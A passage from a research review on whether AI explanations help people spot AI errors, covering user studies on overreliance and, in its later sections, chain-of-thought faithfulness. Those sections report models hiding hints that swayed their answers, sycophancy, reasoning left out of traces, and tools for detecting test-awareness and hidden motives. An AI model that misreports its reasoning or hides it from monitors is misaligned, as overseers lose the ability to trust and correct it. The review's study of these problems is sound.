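Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a check would catch 80 percent of its errors, and each error caught is worth $0.50. The expected gain from a check is 0.2 × 0.8 × $0.50, or $0.08. At $12 an hour, about what most of the maze studies paid, a one-minute check costs $0.20 of the person's time, which is more than the expected gain. Checking would be worthwhile if it took ten seconds, because it would then cost about $0.03.

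With these numbers, any check that takes less than 24 seconds is worth doing. An explanation changes whether a sensible person checks only if it shortens the check from above that limit to below it. This would explain the results for the easy and hard mazes. Anyone can check a small maze quickly, with or without a highlighted path. In a large one, tracing a route from scratch may take minutes, while checking whether a highlighted path hits a wall takes much less time. Written directions save little of this time.

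The rule may also explain why the confidence figure helped in the review experiment. With the other numbers unchanged, a check is worth up to 34 seconds when the chance of error is 28 percent, but only up to about 5 seconds when it is 4 percent. A confidence figure lets people save their effort for the answers that need checking, although it doesn't make the checking itself easier.

If the bonus is one cent instead of fifty, a check is worth only about half a second of time, so the rule predicts that nobody would check. But in an experiment reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), participants spent about half a minute on each short biography for a bonus of only £0.01 per correct answer. This estimate divides the length of the whole session by the number of biographies. Participants presumably also cared about other things, such as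 doing an honest job or keeping a good record on the recruitment platform.

The value in the rule must therefore include more than money. But this makes the account harder to refute, because researchers can explain any result by supposing that people cared more or less than they seemed to. The account is easier to test when researchers change one thing, such as the bonus, and predict whether overreliance will go up or down.

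### When people cannot tell who is right

Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether each of a series of biographies described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction for most of the biographies, and 97 people also saw which words had counted for and against that prediction.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

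difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The 0.2 is there because the most popular of the five professions must get at least a fifth of the votes. The difficulty is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.5 when 60 percent agree, and close to 1 when people are guessing. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.1 to 0.66.

On the easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared for the hardest, a trend that was only just statistically significant (p = .039). When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with people's answers without AI, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of AI help in any group. The trend was also not significant when they measured accuracy instead of agreement (p =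 .118).

Zhang and colleagues analysed only the biographies the AI got wrong, so their results can't show whether the highlighting helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones on the easy biographies.

The biography results are compatible with the maze results, where explanations helped only with the hardest problems, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time, but anyone patient enough will find the exit. In an ambiguous biography, several answers seem plausible however long one looks at it. Suppose a biography describes a doctor who operates on patients, teaches at a university and publishes research. An AI that answers "professor" might highlight "university" and "research". Both words support the answer, but a reader who isn't sure what the person's main job is can't tell that they are not enough to justify it.

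Under the rule, a large maze increases the effort of checking, while an ambiguous biography lowers the chance of catching an error. If that chance falls from 80 to 10 percent, the expected gain in the earlier example drops from eight cents to one, enough to justify only three seconds of checking. Making the explanation quicker to read would hardly help. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since highlighting helped with mistakes that most people could recognise on their own.

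The title of the biography paper is slightly too strong, though. People in the maze experiments didn't know the right exit, but they could still verify the AI's path because a path through a wall is wrong whatever the right answer is. Users need some way to test the explanation, and knowing the answer is only one such way. Clinicians looking at a heatmap often have neither the answer nor another way to test the explanation. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues seems sensible. They would use such explanations to help people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation, and look for other kinds of help with hard ones, such as medical diagnoses.

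### Who benefits from an explanation

In the hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations depended on how much people enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a short questionnaire. People who enjoy thinking might be expected to benefit most, because checking feels like less effort to them.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some had seen how much each factor contributed to the particular prediction, while others had seen rules or summaries of the model's behaviour. When the AI was wrong and had reported low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer less often with the list of factors (11 percent) than with rules or summaries (28 percent). People with a high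 need for cognition copied it more often with the list (24 percent, against 17 percent).

Perhaps people who like thinking used the factors to build a convincing case for the AI's answer. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = .041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the statistical model in the same paper. For job applications, the model's coefficients imply that copying fell from about 81 to 62 percent in one group and rose from about 67 to 80 percent in the other. These changes go in the same directions as the reported percentages, but the levels differ too much for either set of figures to guide design.

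### When people would rather not know

Besides taking effort to use, an explanation can contain unwelcome news. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and an AI predicted the risk that borrowers would default on real loans of $10,000 each. Under the design registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants decided whether the lender should approve both of two loans or only one, and only some participants had payoffs that depended on repayment.

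Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though it was the most profitable. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

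Effort alone can't easily explain this, since a financial label doesn't make an explanation much easier to read. Chan's own interpretation, that people chose to stay ignorant, is more natural. Someone who knows that the AI penalises women has to choose between her bonus and her conscience. If she doesn't look at the explanation, she can take the money without feeling that she made that choice. In a cost-benefit account, the explanation itself has negative value for her, so making it easier to understand might give her more reason to avoid it.

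This differs from overreliance as defined here, because the AI's recommendation was not wrong about profit. The participants who avoided explanations may have judged accurately how well the AI predicted defaults. They avoided learning how it reached those predictions, which an explanation is well suited to show to people who want to know.

A secondary experiment by Chan suggests that people also make an ordinary error of judgment. Participants undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented their private information and improved their decisions. To judge what an explanation is worth, a person has to imagine what it might reveal and what she would do in each case, and participants failed to do this. So even if people weigh costs and benefits, they can misjudge the benefits.

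### Explanations as a reason to stop checking

An explanation might also reduce checking by making the AI look competent, or by making users feel less responsible for its mistakes. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They had 200 people make twelve judgments each about whether a used car was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI designed to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which factors had influenced each prediction, as calculated with SHAP.

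The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who did so more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations may therefore encourage the mistakes they should prevent. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues thus describe explanations as having two competing effects.

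The shift in responsibility fits the cost-benefit account, because a user has less to gain from catching a mistake if it would be the AI's fault.

But Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations. The later links in the chain are correlations, mostly between answers on the same questionnaire. People filled it in after the task, so following the AI twelve times may well have led them to say that it was responsible. Seeing explanations, the one randomised factor, had much weaker correlations, at 0.105 with the number of harmful switches, 0.100 with holding the AI responsible and 0.097 with trust in its competence. In a sample of 200, chance could easily produce correlations this small. The experiment gives a reason to study responsibility more closely, but little evidence that explanations made people's decisions worse.

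### Whether long experiments make people careless

Nearly all these results come from experiments in which people judged one case after another on a screen, sometimes as many as 50. Most jobs are not like this, and participants might stop paying attention after dozens of similar cases, such as beer reviews. If so, the experiments may have caused some of the overreliance they measured. Zhang, Tong and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* and tried to test it.

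In one study, 47 people each classified 50 biographies. The AI's prediction was wrong for one biography in every block of five. One group did all 50 in a single session. The other group received one block at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between blocks. Some people in each group saw highlighted words.

People became less careful during the single session. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, according to the fitted trend, and overreliance rose by around 13 percentage points from the first block to the last. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help, and average overreliance was, if anything, higher in those sessions. Over time, it fell slightly for people without explanations and rose for people with them.

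Each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so these differences may not mean much. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been as tiresome as the long one. Zhang, Tong and colleagues do not settle on a cause, because people might also trust an AI more the longer they use it, regardless of how pleasant the schedule is.

Tedium may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain all the overreliance in this research. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only six cases with AI predictions, and the biased models still misled them.

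## Explanations that language models write for their own answers

Highlighted words and heatmaps point to parts of the case, so the user at least knows where to look. A chatbot usually follows its answer with a paragraph of fluent prose instead, generated by the same language model. This explanation may contain facts the user has never heard of, and it reads much like the work of a person who knows the subject.

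A language model's explanation of its own answer gives reasons to believe that answer, but those reasons may or may not describe what actually produced it. The explanation can help a user catch mistakes only if the reasons for wrong answers look worse than the reasons for right ones, and often they don't.

### One question, two explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT explain both the right and the wrong answer to the same factual questions. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The correct answer is no, but ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting each answer, using nearly the same figures in both. Its explanation for "no" put Brazil's population at roughly 213 million out of about 440 million on the continent, or 48 percent. Its explanation for "yes" put it at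 around 213 million out of around 430 million, or just under half.

Once a language model's text contains an answer, the model naturally continues with a paragraph supporting it, whatever the answer is. The researchers deliberately asked the chatbot for the wrong explanations, but they report that it wrote similar ones when they just asked it the question.

### What explanations and links changed

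Kim and colleagues then gave 308 American adults eight questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. To find questions that most people could not answer, they tested 32 on another 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links to web pages. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

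The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted, with d′ and c calculated from those shares.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

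The d′ in the first row is negative because of the choice of questions. Most people's hunches about them were wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta seemed more plausible than a right one.

Adding an explanation moved response bias (c) by about 0.25 towards acceptance, with or without links, so people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The changes in sensitivity (d′) were small compared with its margin of error, which is about ±0.2 if we treat all judgments as independent. Links hardly changed c, but they raised d′ by 0.48 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one. Only the 0.48 increase is clearly more than chance would produce.

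Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When answers came with an explanation but no links, right ones were rated 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. An explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 percent for right answers, and from 65 to 28 percent for wrong ones. So the explanations satisfied people about equally whether Theta was right or wrong. Similarly, the students in Palod and colleagues' experiment liked one-sided explanations best and accepted the largest number of wrong answers with them.

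Explanations can still help people when an AI is usually right. If only one in ten of Theta's answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would be right about 72 percent of the time with an explanation and 63 percent with the answer alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links and ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still went along with the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. Answering took about two minutes with a click and one minute without, and everyone earned the same $3.75, so under the cost-benefit rule from the last section we might expect nobody to click.

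The links also led to real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate as far as the researchers could tell. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem with an assistant that cites irrelevant or made-up pages.

### An answer that contradicts itself

The wrong answer about Brazil contradicts itself. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, but the explanation puts Brazil at 213 million. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about South America, just as people in the maze experiments could see that a path ran through a wall without knowing where the exit was. One participant did the calculation and wrote that the true share was "closer to 50%".

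Two other wrong answers were also contradicted by their own explanations. One was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but its explanation gave 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. The other was that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but its explanation mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

People accepted the three wrong answers with inconsistent explanations 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations and 73.2 percent for wrong answers with no explanation. A contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation. Kim and colleagues describe overreliance as lower than with no explanation, but the 3.5-point difference could easily be chance.

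An acceptance rate of seven in ten is still high when the correct answer follows from the text on the screen. The comparison is also less reliable than the main experiment, because the researchers found the contradictions afterwards, in three of the 12 wrong explanations, rather than planting them. Something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

Readers also can't rely on an explanation to contain such a contradiction. If the chatbot had left out the two population figures, nothing in its explanation for "yes" would have revealed the error. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, which may make their remaining errors harder to spot.

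### Length and confidence

When a person gives a detailed explanation, the detail is some evidence of knowledge, because someone who knows little about lungs, for example, usually can't say much about them. But a language model can write 180 words about anything with very little computation. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and Kim and colleagues think a preference for wordy answers is probably why chatbots explain so much by default.

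Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how the explanations a language model writes for its own answers affect readers' confidence. They compared the model's estimate of whether an answer is right with the reader's estimate.

For a multiple-choice question, the model's estimate comes from the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. If C is the most probable letter, then

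model confidence = p(C) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

In the researchers' hypothetical example, the model gives answer C a probability of 46 percent, so by the model's own figures C is more likely to be wrong than right. The researchers separately ask the model to explain why the answer is C. A reader who sees the question and this explanation, which doesn't convey that uncertainty, puts the chance that C is right at 95 percent.

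Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two estimates the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse readers are than the model's own probabilities at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, including many where confidence was low, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high even if they judged each explanation sensibly.

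This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on length. Another 179 people read explanations that varied in how long they were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. (Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, which is a matter of redesigning explanations.)

A chatbot could also show only its confidence. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes after reading its explanation and 37.5 percent after seeing only its confidence. In August 2026 the researchers gave their paper, first called "The Persuasion Paradox", a milder title and reported that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested were not statistically significant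 (p = .055). The higher catch rate with confidence alone is consistent with the beer review results in Bansal and colleagues' study, where a confidence figure did as well as highlighted words, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Asking the AI to explain further

A reader who doubts a chatbot's explanation can ask about it, which isn't possible with a heatmap. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that explained an AI system in conversation. People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more. Both groups clearly overrelied on the system, and overreliance was worse when a large language model powered the conversation.

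So conversation taught people about the system, but this evidently didn't help them tell when it was wrong about the case in front of them. He and Aishwarya suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. Most people, for example, feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. This is plausible, but the result could also have a simpler cause, since people who trust a system more may check it less.

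Kim and colleagues saw something similar in a small study before their main experiment. Sixteen people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They then retried the questions using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking the chatbot to explain why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

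Follow-up questions did help one participant, who had noticed an inconsistency in ChatGPT's answers. The participant had to find out whether Tesla showed its first car before or after Dropbox was founded (2007). ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. After three more rounds of going through the details with ChatGPT, the participant got the right answer.

Without a clue like this, a follow-up question mostly produces more text from the same model. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also warns that when professionals question a model's output, the model can respond by defending it and generating arguments for accepting it. This happened to one participant in Liu and colleagues' log study, but the chatbot in that study had instructions to defend its mistakes.

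### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

A written argument might carry more weight when people judge whether a new venture deserves a chance than when they answer a question they could look up, such as the population of Brazil. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care and decide which should advance to the next round.

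Each person was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI help, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail each proposal, or the recommendation with GPT-4's reasons. People were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had GPT-4's advice. When GPT-4 advised failing a proposal on factual criteria, adding its reasons made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. When the criteria were matters of opinion, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. This may be because people can check a fact for themselves but have little basis for rejecting a well-written opinion.

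These figures measure only agreement, so they don't show whether the reasons did any good. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about this version of the research, nevertheless said the recommendations with reasons "stood out as particularly effective" and pointed out that people were more likely to follow them. By that standard, persuasive reasons for a wrong recommendation would also count as effective.

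The researchers changed their view of the experiment. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and Boussioux (2025) presented the experiment's 3,002 decisions as evidence of a paradox in human oversight. The newest version compares those decisions with independent experts' decisions. Its abstract, which the seminar organiser TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, reports that recommendations improved people's decisions when given without reasons, but not with them. When given reasons, people were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and they rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have passed.

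One explanation may be that a rejection is easier to argue for, because one convincing fault can be enough to fail a proposal, while arguing for passing it means showing that nothing is seriously wrong. The researchers themselves point to negativity bias, people's habit of giving bad news more weight than good, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the paper.

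According to the same summary, people agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75 percent of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54 percent among people who worked without its advice. If these figures are right, the reasons hardly changed how often people agreed with GPT-4, and the harm came from which recommendations they followed. The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, which is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but nobody yet knows which of the ventures would have succeeded.

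According to the newest abstract, the reasons were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". But mouse-tracking data in the 2025 version suggest that the reasons didn't stop everyone from checking. When GPT-4 advised failing a proposal on factual criteria, people who clicked more overrode the advice more often, particularly when it came with reasons. Some people may have clicked more because they already disagreed, though.

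Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes all 228 people as experienced evaluators, but 156 of them were community screeners. The other 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The 2025 version found similar effects in both groups. A connection to MIT Solve is a loose measure of expertise, so this result doesn't show that expertise never helps. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), apparently about the same study, adds that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

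### How often people question answers in real conversations

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined what users typed after a chatbot's answer in 98,007 real conversations, which the users had shared publicly or agreed to share. A language model sorted the replies. Some users asked for support for the answer ("What is your source?"), some disputed it, and others carried on with the conversation.

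Of 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7 percent asked for support or disputed it. The study did not establish which answers were wrong, so this figure does not show how often users caught errors. It also leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying. Someone who fully trusts an answer has little reason to write back, so people probably question a smaller share of all answers in the chat itself. But a user who checked an answer elsewhere and found it correct is counted as having carried on without questioning it.

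Biswas and Lin also calculated how replies varied with features of the answer. If 100 users would otherwise have asked for support for every 1,000 who carried on, a ratio of 1.10 means that 110 asked for every 1,000 who carried on when the feature was present.

| Feature of the chatbot's answer | Asking for support | Disputing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
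| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

None of this shows that the features caused the replies. For example, chatbots may include web addresses more often on topics where users are already doubtful. The figures for web addresses also come from a cruder statistical model, because so few answers included them. The pattern also varied by task. In technical help, users asked for support slightly more often after an uncertain answer but disputed it less often. Answers with visible reasoning traces tended to draw more disputes in one of the two collections of conversations and more requests for support in the other.

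These features were weak predictors of what a user would do. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on them scored 0.551, compared with 0.592 for predictions based on the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation.

A small group of conversations contained much of the scrutiny. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed at least about 71 percent of answers. These made up 14.0 percent of conversations about technical help but only 5.2 percent of conversations about writing, perhaps because a user who runs faulty code often discovers the fault at once, while a false claim in an essay can go unnoticed.

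Links, which helped Kim and colleagues' participants most, were rare in these conversations. A search for typical phrases found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of the answers, though a check of a small sample suggests that about a third of these were misidentified. Only 1.3 percent of the answers contained a web address. The true difference between the two rates is probably smaller, because the saved conversations seem to lack some links that users saw. Only 0.5 percent of the saved answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contained a web address, yet Kim and colleagues got five to ten links with every answer they requested from it.

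## What happens when the explanation is empty or false

A user can follow a link to check that Brazil has about 213 million people, but she can't tell from the link whether the chatbot used that figure to reach its answer. Usually she can only rely on the chatbot's explanation for that. The explanation can correct her view of the AI only if it describes the AI accurately. Many explanations don't, so she also needs a way to identify the accurate ones.

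An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the model's answer. Suppose a bank's AI turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the app gives two missed payments as the reason. She did miss them, but the explanation is unfaithful because they didn't cause the rejection. If she clears her debts and applies again from the same postcode, the AI will turn her down again.

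### Planting a hint

Nobody can tell why a language model gave an answer by inspecting its parameters, so researchers introduce a reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

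The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave reasons unrelated to its position. Across 13 reasoning tasks, planted biases like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that matched the bias, and only one mentioned it.

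Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" are trained to produce a long reasoning trace before they answer, which might have made the trace a better record. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so a long trace isn't necessarily a complete one.

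### Twelve newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Five hints given in words changed 10,276 answers. A separate language model, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and was not noticeably higher for bigger ones.

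Young also scored the same traces in a second way, which counted a trace as faithful as soon as it contained a telltale phrase and used a panel of judges only for the rest. The two methods disagree a good deal:

| Hint, if the planted answer is C | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by phrases first | Acknowledged, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
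| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags attached to the question give C as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key, and it gives C | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them the judge did not think the reasoning was presented as depending on the professor's opinion. A trace might mention that opinion, work through some chemistry, and then give C as if the calculation had produced it. Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on what we want from it. The professor case is probably the most important one for ordinary users, because a user who tells a chatbot her opinion before asking for its view is in much the same position as the professor. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the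 user is wrong, can then look like analysis.

The 69.7 percent figure does not show progress since 2025. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39 percent in Anthropic's test, and suggests that blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and perhaps an updated model explain the higher score.

The figure for the earlier-conversation hint may also be too low. Young counted every switch to the planted answer as caused by the hint, but models sometimes change their answers by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge in the trace. A sixth hint, which only moved the planted answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in nearly 6,000 attempts. If about that many happened by chance with every hint, they would make up 29 percent of the switches attributed to the earlier conversation, but only 6 percent of those attributed to the stolen answer key.

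Young also cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning traces included references to 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. So when a hint helped the model, a reader would usually have thought it reached the answer on its own.

Many people read only the final answer, so they learn even less about what influenced it. When models followed a hint in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a search found words connected with the hint in 32.9 percent of the final answers. In another 55.4 percent of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning trace, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed a hint 819 times without ever mentioning it in its answers.

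In the first paper, Young wrote that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment. That seems too strong. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply of just "C" omits everything else, including the hint. The search terms also include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. But whatever the cause, someone who read only the answers would have had no warning in about two thirds of cases.

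### Reasoning that is never written down

A model can also work something out without writing any text about it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems when they write no reasoning. Models that predicted text better after initial training were better at this, and some changes to a model's design improved it further. Later stages of training could also make models better at controlling what their reasoning traces contain. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from a trace, but the researchers expect traces to become less useful as models become more intelligent.

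The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. So even if every line of a reasoning trace is accurate, the trace may cover a shrinking share of the model's reasoning, and users can't see how much is missing.

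Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace helps a reader predict its output. The method helped with all three models tested whose traces other training had made less useful. In ordinary models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace. This is encouraging for people who monitor AI systems, but predictability is a different goal from faithfulness. A trace filled with arguments for C predicts the answer C very well, even with no mention of the professor.

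### Putting a model's internal activity into words

Researchers can also examine the activity inside the model instead of its written reasoning. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns these lists into sentences. One copy of the model produces the activations, a second learns to describe them in words, and a third tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. In training, a description scores higher the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.

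In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. The tool's descriptions pointed to that possibility 16 percent of the time. Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motivation and set an automated investigator to uncover it. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3 percent without it, but most attempts still failed.

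The descriptions can be wrong. One claimed that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a wrong description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description that misleads a human reader could presumably still score well if the third copy can rebuild the right numbers from it. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

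In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, was putting more of its effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason was that models were doing more reasoning that they don't write out, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect their internal activity directly. These tools are for specialists with access to a model's internals, so people using a chat window still have to judge an explanation by reading it.

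### Reasons with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60 percent of people agreed without being given a reason, 94 percent agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93 percent agreed when it was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain the need to jump the queue. When the person had more to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

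Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype food-recommendation app in a laboratory. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and the third got explanations that conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it relied on what people said about their trust. Langer's larger request also suggests that people examine reasons more closely when more depends on them, so empty explanations may be less effective for decisions riskier than choosing a meal.

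Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that even data scientists often misread tools made for their profession. The researchers watched 11 of them examine a model that predicted people's incomes, and then surveyed 197 more. The tools, which included SHAP, the method from the used-car experiment, drew charts of how each factor affected the predictions.

The researchers had replaced the real age of some high earners with 38, so the chart showed income jumping at exactly that age. The jump should have made a data scientist suspicious of the data. One participant didn't know why 38 mattered but accepted it because the explanation showed it. In the survey, few people could accurately describe what the charts displayed.

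The explanation here was faithful, because the chart showed that the model treated 38 as special, and it did. The data scientists took an accurate account of a faulty model as a reason to trust the model, much as the clinicians in Jabbour's study failed to make use of heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray.

### Honest and deceptive explanations

Comparing explanations seems to help. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked people how much they trusted a language model's suggested news headlines. When people could compare several responses, an explanation raised their trust, and their trust also depended on whether the explanation was faithful. When they saw each response on its own, as chatbot users normally do, these differences disappeared, and they trusted deceptive responses as much as the others. However, a news story has no single correct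 headline, so people had little to check an explanation against.

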